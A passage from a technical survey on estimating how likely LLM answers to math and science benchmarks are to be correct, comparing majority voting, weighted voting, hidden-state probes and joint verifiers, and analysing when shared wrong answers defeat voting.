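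The example is extreme, but learned scores tend to be overconfident. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which uses a learned correctness score as a training reward, also found that the score becomes overconfident on hard problems.

Statisticians know a related effect as the optimizer's curse. When someone measures several options with some error and picks the one with the best measurement, that measurement is on average too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the excess, in the setting of AI systems that choose among proposed changes to themselves. If the option was chosen on fresh data,

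expected excess = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the options, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 0 for one option, about 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64, so its growth slows as options are added. On Omni-MATH, the probe's ECE exceeded its one-candidate value by 0.109 with four candidates, 0.209 with 16 and 0.298 with 64, growing slightly faster than κ.

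The match can only be rough, since the formula describes unbounded measurements and the probe's scores lie between 0 and 1. A more basic difference is that calibrated scores can already allow for their own noise. If a score is calibrated on each problem separately, and the solutions' correctness is otherwise unrelated, it has been lowered enough that picking the highest does not cause overconfidence. But a verifier fitted to a mixture of problems is corrected for noise only on average. That correction is too small on a hard problem, where almost every candidate is wrong and a high score is much more likely to be a mistake.

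*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) found the selection effect with other models and another method. Balaji used labelled GSM8K solutions, one ordinary sample per problem, to choose a score cutoff meant to keep the error rate among accepted solutions below a target. Balaji then applied the cutoff to the highest-scoring of 32 samples. The procedure produced a cutoff for four combinations of model and score, and in three of them the error rate was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target.

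One remedy is to recalibrate on returned answers instead of all candidates, which would replace 0.9 with 0.47 in the 19-question example. The ECE would fall to 0, but easy and hard questions would get the same confidence, so a user couldn't use it to decide which answers to trust. Also using the number of high-scoring candidates in the recalibration would completely separate the easy questions from the hard ones. *StartLux-Decision* fits recalibration maps of this kind, with candidate scores and counts among the inputs, and warns that a finite sample does not guarantee exact calibration.

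### Weighted voting

Weighted voting adds up the scores of the candidates that give each answer, then normalises the totals. This takes the other candidates into account without further training. For example, if one candidate scores 0.9 and nine candidates with different answers score 0.1 each, the first candidate's answer gets a confidence of 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5.

On AIME, weighted voting had an ECE of 0.122 for returned answers, compared with 0.301 for the isolated probe and 0.173 for vote share. Voting with the probe's scores as weights was right slightly less often than choosing the highest-scoring candidate (47.9% of problems against 49.0%). On Omni-MATH, weighted voting had an ECE of 0.289, much lower than the probe's 0.419 but no better than vote share's 0.283.

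The normalisation is a likely reason for the weaker result on Omni-MATH, since hard problems more often have no right answer among the candidates. In the 19-question example, weighted voting gives a confidence of 1.0 on every question, because every candidate except the overrated one has a score of 0. The ECE rises from 0.43 to 0.53.

Weighted voting can also give a correct answer low confidence. Kim and colleagues show an Omni-MATH problem on which only one of 16 solutions was correct. The probe scored that solution highest, but weighted voting greatly reduced its confidence because no other solution gave the same answer.

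Weighted voting made the probe's confidence estimates for individual candidates worse, raising the Brier score from 0.086 to 0.122 on AIME and from 0.134 to 0.176 on Omni-MATH. The raw scores are therefore better for labeling each solution as right or wrong, even though weighted voting gives a better confidence estimate for the returned answer.

Most research on weighted voting measures only accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which trains models to state a confidence along with each answer, weighting votes by this number gave more accurate results than either a plain vote or choosing the most confident answer. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, go further and derive the weights a vote ought to use. They assume that solutions are independent, that the policy is right with probability q, and that its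 errors are spread evenly over the other m − 1 answers. The best weight for a solution is then

log [P(score | right) / P(score | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

The first term is the evidence from the verifier, and the second is the evidence from the vote. The sum of an answer's weights is its log-likelihood, up to a constant shared by all answers. Kuang and colleagues use the sums only to pick an answer, but exponentiating and normalising them would give a probability for each answer, if one of the answers is right.

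The divisibility example, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes for 47, 53, 46 and 48, shows how this differs from adding up scores. If q is 0.4 and m is 4, the second term is log(0.4 × 3 / 0.6) = log 2, so each vote doubles the odds of its answer. Without a verifier, the four answers have relative weights of 16, 8, 4 and 2, and 47 gets a probability of 16/30, or 0.53, compared with a vote share of 0.4. If a verifier gives the three solutions ending in 53 a low score that is four times as common among wrong solutions as among right ones, and scores the rest neutrally, each vote for 53 halves its odds instead of doubling them. The weight of 53 falls from 8 to 0.125, and the probability of 47 rises to 0.72.

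Kuang and colleagues estimated the best weights for combinations of five policies and seven PRMs on MATH problems. Low PRM scores consistently received negative weights, so a solution with a low enough score counted against its own answer. Ordinary weighted voting cannot do this because it only adds positive numbers. The relationship between score and weight differed greatly between combinations. With one of the PRMs, voting with weights fitted to labelled examples averaged 61.2% accuracy across the policies, compared with 58.2% for ordinary weighted voting.

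They did not measure calibration, and the resulting probabilities may well be miscalibrated with many samples. In the example, 64 samples in about the same proportions might give 26 votes for the answer 47 and 19 for 53. Without a verifier, the formula then gives odds of 2⁷, or 128 to 1, in favor of 47. Those odds are justified only if errors are independent and evenly spread, and the 19 identical errors suggest they are not.

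### A verifier that reads all the samples

Kim and colleagues' own method, the Multi-Sequence Verifier, learns how to combine the candidates. It is a single transformer layer placed on top of the policy, and it works in four steps:

1. It takes the policy's hidden states for the tokens of the final answer in all 64 solutions.
2. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, runs under three restrictions in parallel. One version covers the tokens of all solutions, another only those of the same solution, and another only those of solutions with an equivalent answer. The layer learns how to mix the results.
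3. A small network adds the vote share of the candidate's answer as a further input, and the layer outputs a log-odds of correctness.
4. Solutions with equivalent answers have their log-odds averaged, and the average is converted back to a probability.

Averaging in the last step reduces the effect of a single inflated score. If three solutions share an answer and would have had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 without averaging, all three get 0.5. Training uses cross-entropy on the same 224 problems as the probe. The probabilities do not have to add up to 1 across answers, so the joint verifier, unlike weighted voting, can give low confidence to every answer on a problem.

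The joint verifier's ECE for returned answers was 0.132 on MATH, 0.075 on AIME and 0.130 on Omni-MATH. On AIME and Omni-MATH, this was less than half the ECE of vote share. The verifier also returned more right answers than the probe or the vote, with an accuracy of 51% on AIME and 35% on Omni-MATH. On MATH, its ECE was no better than vote share's 0.126, although 76% of its answers were right, compared with 73% for the vote. Its ECE was also fairly high on AMC12, at 0.173. Its ECE on AIME varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

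The joint verifier also had lower Brier scores over all candidates. On AIME, its score fell from 0.069 with 4 candidates to 0.057 with 16 and 0.039 with 64, the last less than half the isolated probe's score.

As a control, Kim and colleagues trained and tested the same architecture on one solution at a time. It did about as well as the probe or slightly worse, so the extra layer is not enough by itself, and the verifier needs the other samples. In a related test on intermediate answers, with 16 solutions per AIME problem, removing the attention between equivalent answers raised the Brier score from 0.038 to 0.045, while removing the attention across all solutions raised it only to 0.040. Knowing which solutions agree seems to matter more than the content of those that disagree.

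The study does not show how much of this gain a simpler method could achieve. Its baseline for combining scores with votes is weighted voting, which has no parameters to fit. A regression on the probe's score and the vote share might recover part of the gain.

Both voting and the joint verifier depend on software that decides which answers are equivalent. Kim and colleagues replaced the algebra library with a text-similarity measure that agreed with it on 89% of pairs. Weighted voting's accuracy on Omni-MATH fell from 32.1% to 30.1%, while that of a joint verifier trained with the flawed measure, and without the averaging step, fell only from 34.8% to 34.4%. Vote share is more vulnerable to such errors, because mistakenly splitting one answer into two directly lowers the reported confidence.

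### How far the comparison reaches

The policy was small, and 4,096 tokens is a tight limit for a reasoning model on competition problems. When a solution reached the limit, the researchers appended a prompt for an answer. The probe might detect an unfinished solution from hidden states more easily than a subtle error in a finished one. If so, its lead over vote share on AIME could shrink with a longer limit.

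The probe and the joint verifier were also trained on solutions from the same policy whose solutions they later scored, which is the most favourable case for a trained verifier. Kim and colleagues repeated the candidate test with three other policies, but trained new verifiers for each. For Qwen3-1.7B on AIME, the joint verifier's Brier score was 0.051, against 0.077 for the best isolated verifier. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH, the scores were 0.057 and 0.132. The joint verifier's ECE for Qwen3-1.7B was no better than the probe's (0.064 against 0.063), so its lower Brier score there came from better ranking.

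Other studies that compare the estimators in pairs support the trained verifier's advantage over token probability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested a probe on Qwen3-8B, using math benchmarks that differed from its training data. The probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.752 and 0.270 for token probability. On a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe still ranked answers better than the stated confidence did (AUROC 0.929 against 0.865), but it was slightly less well calibrated (ECE 0.143 against 0.125). *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found probes substantially better calibrated than stated confidence on factual questions.

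For a fairer test of token probabilities, Balaji fitted a regression to five summary statistics of each solution's log-probabilities. A probe on hidden states still let the procedure accept more solutions in all seven models tested, about 1.8 times as many when the target error rate was the model's own average and 3.1 times as many when it was a quarter lower. For Qwen3.5-4B, which got 16% of its solutions wrong, the stricter target was about 12%. On average, the procedure could accept 39% of solutions with the probe and 11% with token probabilities. However, with only 67 to 158 labelled problems for setting cutoffs, it often could not certify any cutoff. For Qwen3-8B, whose error rate was 9%, it accepted almost nothing under the stricter target with either score.

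There is less pairwise evidence on vote share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared it with P(True) and stated confidence for GPT-4.1-mini, on 50 GPQA questions and 50 AIME problems. On GPQA, vote share had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence had the better risk-coverage curve, with an area of 0.30 against 0.44 (lower is better). Averaging the ranks gave the lowest ECE, 0.13. Fifty questions are too few to establish any of these differences, and on AIME the model was right so rarely that every estimator was weak. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that combining vote share with stated confidence gave a higher AUROC on math tasks than either did alone.

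## When most samples agree on a wrong answer

If the policy usually fails to subtract the 6 in the divisibility example, most of its samples end in 53, so the vote returns that wrong answer with high confidence.

### More samples make the error more certain

Suppose the policy ends in 53 with a probability of 0.6 and in 47, the right answer, with a probability of 0.4. One sample is then right 40% of the time, and a vote does worse as the number of samples grows:

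| Samples | 1 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the vote is right | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Each sample has a 0.6 probability of adding one vote to the answer 53's lead over 47 and a 0.4 probability of subtracting one, so the lead grows by 0.2 votes per sample on average. After 101 samples, the expected lead is about 20 votes, with a standard deviation of about 10. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of samples, K, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √K, so 47 becomes less likely to win the vote as K increases.

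*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves the general result with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. If the favourite is more probable than a rival by δ, the chance that the rival has at least as many votes after K samples is at most

e^(−Kδ²/2)

This bound goes to zero for every rival, so the vote converges on the favourite. The bound is loose, giving 0.13 for the example at 101 samples when the true figure is 0.02, but it holds for any number of possible answers. The proof does not depend on whether the favourite is correct, which is why Li and Long call voting a "mode amplifier".

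Making the samples more varied, for example by changing the prompt, does not reliably correct a wrong majority. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that variety helps a system that can recognise a right answer, since one right sample is then enough. Voting improves only if the change makes the right answer more common than every wrong one, and it gets worse if the change lowers the right answer's rank.

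On competition problems, these limits are well below perfect accuracy. *Best-of-∞* (2025) estimated that a vote with unlimited samples would score 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.3% for Phi-4-reasoning on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The most common answer was therefore wrong on three problems for the first model and eight for the second. Combining the two models' votes gave 93.3%, one more problem than GPT-OSS-20B alone.

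### How often wrong samples coincide

Wrong samples win a vote when there are enough of them and enough of them agree. Althoubi measures how much they agree with the collision index, the chance that two wrong samples drawn from the same problem have the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n(a) of them end in the wrong answer a, then

collision index = Σ over wrong answers n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

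In the divisibility example, four of the ten samples give the correct answer, 47. The other six are wrong, with three votes for 53, two for 46 and one for 48. The index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5), or 0.27, and 47 wins by four votes to three. The success rate would still be 40% if the six wrong samples all had different answers, but the index would be 0 and 47 would win by four to one. It would also be 40% if all six gave 53, but the index would be 1 and 53 would win by six to four.

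Althoubi used the index to test whether reasoning makes a model repeat its mistakes. Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in training data and size, so the main evidence comes from two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each run with reasoning on and off. Both modes used the same prompts, sampling settings and answer checker. The study also includes four other models and has 74,944 samples in total, half of them from Qwen3.

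Three of the five benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) are in mathematics. The other two (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro) are multiple choice. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects and has ten options per question. The table gives the average collision index.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
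| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on than off in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from only two models.

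A difference in accuracy could also produce this pattern. The index can be computed only for problems with at least two wrong samples, and on MATH-500 the 8B model had 117 such problems with reasoning off but only 25 with it on. Those 25 might be problems with an obvious trap, on which any model would repeat the same mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the ten comparisons using only problems where both modes had at least two wrong samples. One comparison had too few problems left. In the other nine, the index was still higher with reasoning on, and the median difference fell only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.124.

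For mathematics, though, each of the five matched comparisons used only 12 to 28 problems, and none was statistically significant by itself. The evidence for mathematics therefore depends on all five differences having the same sign.

Althoubi also counted distinct answers. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 339 with reasoning on and 522 with it off. These counts are weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. On GPQA Diamond, both modes used all four options, so the rise in coincidences there can't come from a narrower range of answers. One plausible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that reasoning corrects random slips, which lead to varied wrong answers, but not misunderstandings, which lead to the same wrong answer repeatedly.

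### Fewer problems at risk

Reasoning also left fewer problems on which a wrong majority could form. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half of the samples were correct on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The share fell in every comparison, by a factor of 1.4 for the 8B model on GPQA Diamond and 6.5 for the 32B model on AMC. For the 8B model on AIME, it fell from 79.8% to 17.0%. Almost all the harm from repeated errors occurs on problems where more than half of the samples are wrong, because voting chose a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of the problems that a model mostly got right.

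Some right answers still win with a minority of the samples, as 47 does with four votes out of ten. When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for the four reasoning models and 14.4% for the four others. More frequent collisions would produce a difference in this direction, but with so few problems it could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

A simple comparison of accuracy gains gives a misleading picture here. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, which suggests that voting has become much less useful. But the reasoning models had fewer errors left to correct. Althoubi divides each gain by the error rate of a single sample:

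(accuracy of the vote − accuracy of one sample) / (1 − accuracy of one sample)

By this measure, voting removed 25.0% of errors for the reasoning models and 24.9% for the others.

Agreement also remained a good way to rank answers, though its AUROC was slightly lower with reasoning on. For the 8B model, AUROC fell from 0.952 with reasoning off to 0.918 with it on for MATH-500, and from 0.869 to 0.805 for the other four benchmarks together. For the 32B model, it fell from 0.956 to 0.939 on MATH-500 and from 0.893 to 0.830 on the other four. Agreement ranked answers better with reasoning off on only three of the five individual benchmarks. By contrast, the weight on answer log-probability in the 8B model's fitted predictor changed sign.

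Even at an AUROC as high as 0.918, some wrong answers can get all eight votes. These answers rank at the top, among those a user would accept without checking.

On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit the AUROC that any signal from the model itself can reach. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest uniformly. If a is its accuracy and c the chance of guessing right, it knows a share k = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the answers. A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it couldn't distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

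k/a + ½ × (1 − k) × c/a

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA samples. On this assumption, it knew only 18% of the answers, 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses, and the limit on AUROC is 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is still weak, but it is fairer to compare it with 0.735 than with 1.

### High agreement on wrong answers

Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports a much less favourable picture of agreement. In July 2026 Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course had drawn from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from AIME and GPQA Diamond. The rank correlation between the winning answer's vote share and its correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

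These correlations look weaker than they are. A variable with only two values can't have a rank correlation of 1 with a finely graded score. If a share r of the votes is right and no two vote shares are equal, the correlation and AUROC are related by

correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3r(1 − r))

At r = 0.17, a perfect ranking has a correlation of only 0.65. Ties between vote shares make the true AUROC somewhat lower than this formula implies, so the table's last column is an upper estimate.

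| Benchmark | Model | Mean vote share | Votes that were right | Rank correlation | AUROC, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| AIME | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| AIME | GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason | 0.61 | 44% | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| AIME | GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| GPQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
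| GPQA | GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

On AIME, the math benchmark, agreement ranked answers reasonably well, and it correlated more strongly with correctness than on GPQA in every condition. This fits the argument that agreement means more when there are a thousand possible answers instead of four. But vote share greatly overstated the probability of a correct answer on AIME too. For GPT-4.1, it averaged 0.46 when 17% of the votes were right, and its ECE was 0.30. Wrong AIME samples often had no readable answer, so formatting may explain part of the low accuracy.

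On 77% of GPQA questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong (95% interval 40 to 56%). The corresponding error rate for GPT-4.1-mini, when told to reason step by step, was 28%. GPT-4.1 was not told to reason, so its 48% error rate is weak evidence about agreement among full solutions to a math problem.

Part of the agreement on GPQA also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The model's most common answer kept the same content across the shuffles on only 35% of the questions. AIME questions have no answer options, so this bias doesn't arise there.

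The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used. Some GPQA answer keys may also be wrong. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions using recorded April 2025 versions of both models. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), although each model's vote was right 48% of the time. Unrecorded versions therefore don't seem to explain the overconfidence, but the result comes from models that are now old.

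Ding's newest results come from a small test of three Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed on an answer, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 20%. But Opus was right on only 58% of the 48 questions, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning on reached 70% on the full benchmark in Althoubi's study. The selected questions, their answer keys or the way Ding queried the model may therefore have made the task unusually hard. Comparable measurements for the frontier models of late 2026 do not seem to exist yet.

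Larger models do not seem less likely to give the same wrong answer every time, at least on factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5, plus one greedy answer. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. On trivia and science questions, other errors became much rarer as Qwen2.5 grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama from 1 to 70 billion, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. They did not test mathematics, and the low temperature makes complete agreement more likely.

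They then tested whether several confidence scores could separate self-consistent errors from right answers. An entropy score over the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This poor result follows almost entirely from the definition of a self-consistent error. If every wrong answer in the test has complete agreement, a right answer can at best tie with it, and ties count half, so the AUROC can't exceed about 0.5. The results for trained probes are more informative because the definition doesn't prevent a probe from detecting these errors. Probes trained on the same dataset had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the others. The policy's activations therefore contain some evidence of error even when its answers never vary, but less than they do for other errors.

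A model's most likely answer can be wrong on many questions even when voting raises average accuracy. Bahuguna compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because voting pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0 or 1. If a single sample is right 30% of the time, voting can lower accuracy on that question by up to 30 points when a wrong option is the most likely answer, but raise it by up to 70 points when the right option is. Average accuracy can therefore rise even if voting reduces accuracy on most questions.

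Bahuguna's percentages count even very small losses. For example, a question on which 2% of samples are right counts as harmed if the vote is never right. But some losses were large, up to 47 points for Qwen. High agreement did not mean that voting was safe. In the group with the highest agreement, only 52.5% of Qwen's votes and 28.6% of Llama's were right. Both are small models without long reasoning, and Llama's accuracy was close to guessing, so these rates, especially Llama's, may not carry over to stronger models.

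### When overruling the vote pays

A learned verifier can score a minority answer above the majority's. Suppose a system then returns the minority answer on some of N problems. If it replaces R wrong answers with right ones and D right answers with wrong ones, then

change in accuracy = (R − D) / N

Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. The verifier is therefore as accurate as majority voting when it corrects as many wrong majority answers as it replaces right ones.

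This condition is hard to meet because right majorities usually far outnumber the wrong ones that a verifier could rescue. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 questions from five mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 samples was right 87.7% of the time. Per 1,000 cases, a verifier could therefore spoil 784 right majorities but rescue only 93 wrong ones by choosing another sampled answer. To improve on the vote, it must spoil fewer than 5.9% of the right majorities if it rescues half of the 93, or fewer than 2.4% if it rescues a fifth.

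The limit is even lower on easier benchmarks. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) found that voting with Qwen3-4B was right on 94.5% of GSM8K problems, and that one of the two most common answers was right on 97.3%. A verifier choosing between those two could correct at most 27 problems in 1,000. If it corrected half of them but overturned more than 1.4% of the right majorities, it would be less accurate than voting alone.

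In the remaining 123 of Ma and Zhang's 1,000 cases, none of the 16 samples was right. Choosing among them can't produce a right answer, but a good confidence estimate can still be low for all of them. Garg and colleagues' generative verifier became better with training at rejecting both solutions in a pair when both were wrong, and it could do so even when they gave the same wrong answer. A rejection can therefore trigger new solutions in cases where two matching votes would have ended the search.

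A verifier meets the break-even condition if its probabilities are calibrated on the problems where it disagrees with the vote. Suppose it gives the minority answer 0.6 and the majority answer 0.3 on 100 such problems. If those probabilities are calibrated, switching to the minority answer corrects about 60 wrong answers and replaces about 30 right ones. Calibration over all problems does not guarantee calibration on the disagreements, because they are not a random sample and may include most of the verifier's mistakes.

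In the Omni-MATH example from Kim and colleagues, only one of 16 solutions was correct, and the isolated probe gave it the highest score. Choosing by probe score therefore gives the correct answer, whereas a plain vote can't return an answer with one vote when another has more.

On AIME, the probe's top candidate was right on 49% of problems and the vote on 36%, so following the probe rescued 13 more problems per 100 than it spoiled. Kim and colleagues do not report the two counts separately. The probe was trained on data from the same policy, which was weak enough on AIME to leave many wrong majorities.

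### Other ways to challenge the majority

Ma and Zhang's main comparison tests, without a trained verifier, whether eight further attempts at the problem can justify replacing the answer that won the vote. The system replaces that answer only if at least k of the eight attempts agree on a different one. The attempts came from the same model, from programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, or from a second model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

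| Source of the eight attempts | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More attempts by the same model hardly ever changed the answer, as expected from the limit argument. Programs did better, correcting a wrong answer in 2.8 of every 100 cases at k = 5 and making a right answer wrong in 0.7. At k = 6, they corrected 2.6 per 100 and made no right answers wrong. Requiring more agreement mostly reduced the number of changes without making each change more reliable. With a more accurate second model, 84% of the changes at k = 7 were corrections, compared with 54% at k = 8, though unanimous changes occurred on only five questions.

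The large gains from adding a more accurate model are of limited use, because that model could answer the question alone. DeepSeek-R1-8B's vote was right 69.6% of the time, and adding Qwen3-30B at k = 5 raised this by 14 percentage points. A vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B samples alone was slightly more accurate than the combination. Adding a less accurate second model made no statistically significant difference to accuracy at any threshold.

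In supplementary tests, Ma and Zhang had language models judge the leading answers from DeepSeek-R1-8B. Accuracy rose only 0.1 points when DeepSeek-R1-8B judged its own answers under a strict rule. When the larger gpt-oss-120b chose among them, accuracy rose 4.9 points on one group of problems and fell 1.1 points on another.

Cai and colleagues get more from the same model by asking it different questions. Their method describes how each of the two leading answers interprets the problem, then has the model solve the problem again with such a description to guide it. It also collects solutions in which the model states its own interpretation first. For each of the three sets of solutions, the method compares the number of votes for the challenger and for the majority answer, after adding 1 to both counts. The evidence for a change is

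log(ratio in the original vote) + r₁ × log(ratio with stated interpretations) + r₂ × log(ratio with guided solutions)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of new attempts that ended in either of the two answers. In one case the majority answer led 18 votes to 4, but the challenger led 13 to 8 and 4 to 0 in the new attempts. If r₁ and r₂ were both 1, the sum would be log(5/19) + log(14/9) + log(5/1), or −1.34 + 0.44 + 1.61 = 0.72. A positive sum favours the challenger, which was the correct answer in this case.

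This method improved accuracy in all nine combinations of three model families and three math benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B on high-school mathematics questions, accuracy rose by about four points. Most of the more direct approaches that Cai and colleagues tried, such as asking the model to review its solutions or ranking them by hidden states, overturned more correct majority answers than they fixed wrong ones. The sum isn't a calibrated log-odds because attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so they provide less evidence than independent attempts would.

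### Errors that policy and verifier share

A verifier that also misses the double-counted multiples will give the solutions ending in 53 a high score. Its agreement with the vote is then weak evidence that 53 is correct, because both results come from the same mistake.

In Ma and Zhang's data, how often new attempts repeated a wrong majority answer depended on their source. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of eight new attempts by the same model repeated the wrong answer in 31% of cases. The figure was 17% for a more accurate second model and 11% for executed programs. However, in 29% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, fewer than five programs produced a usable answer.

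Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They therefore trained a second probe on another model's activations as it read the policy's answer, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Even a 3-billion-parameter model from another family helped, raising the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's errors from 0.825 to 0.845.

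Errors overlapped more in Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). Their preferences for particular answer letters alone would produce a match 31% of the time. Ding counts only questions that both models got wrong, each with three wrong options, whereas Tan and colleagues also include questions that the second model answered correctly or inconsistently. Both results are compatible with a second model that catches many of the first model's errors but repeats others for the same reasons.

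A verifier's overall accuracy can conceal this problem, because only its accuracy on disputed questions affects the result. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, recorded seven samples per problem as right or wrong votes and replaced one of them with the verdict of a second model. One vote can change the majority only when the split is four to three. Let P₃ and P₄ be the shares of these close cases with three and four right votes, and let a₃ and a₄ be the second model's accuracy in each. The change in accuracy on close cases is

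(4/7) × [P₃ × a₃ − P₄ × (1 − a₄)]

The factor 4/7 is the chance of removing a vote from the winning side. The first term in the brackets counts wrong majorities that are corrected, and the second counts correct majorities that are overturned, so this is the earlier break-even condition applied to close votes.

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked GPT-4o-mini's answers on 190 harder MATH-500 problems, the expression in brackets was 0.559 × 0.939 − 0.441 × 0.231, and accuracy on close votes rose by 24.2 points. When GPT-4o-mini checked DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers, the expression was 0.255 × 0.462 − 0.745 × 0.421, and accuracy fell by 11.2 points. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker checker, was often wrong on close votes, and the majority was already right in most of them.

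In a test on coding problems, GPT-4.1-mini, used as a checker, was right 87% of the time overall, about as often as the model it checked, but only 36% of the time on close votes. Accuracy on those votes fell by 24.5 points. The result comes from 14 close votes on nine tasks, so it only illustrates what can happen. The checker's errors also correlated more strongly with the checked model's samples (0.53) than those samples did with one another (0.46), although problem difficulty alone could cause much of that correlation.

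Shu's procedure needs the reference answers because it counts all wrong samples as votes for the same side. A real vote counts each distinct wrong answer separately. When Shu counted the math votes that way, the stronger checker still helped, but the harm from the weaker one shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

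## Harder problems, new subjects and different models

A confidence estimate that is calibrated on one benchmark may be badly off on another if the problems are harder, the subject or answer format is new (such as multiple-choice chemistry instead of free-form mathematics), or a different model writes the solutions.

### What each shift breaks

Let x be an estimator's input, such as the vote share or the text of a solution. A calibrated estimator outputs P(correct | x). If a shift only changes how often each x occurs, this probability stays the same, and the estimator remains calibrated wherever it had enough data. A shift can break calibration when x leaves out something that affects whether the answer is correct.

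Vote share doesn't account for how hard the benchmark is. Suppose correct and incorrect winning answers are equally likely to have a vote share of 0.6. A winning answer with that share is then correct 80% of the time on a benchmark where voting gets 80% of problems right, and 30% of the time on one where voting gets 30% right.

A verifier whose only input is text isn't given the identity of the model that wrote it, so more training data from the old model can't correct the verifier's estimates for a new one.

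The table lists the assumption that each shift can break.

| Estimator | Harder problems | New subject or format | Different policy |
|---|---|---|---|
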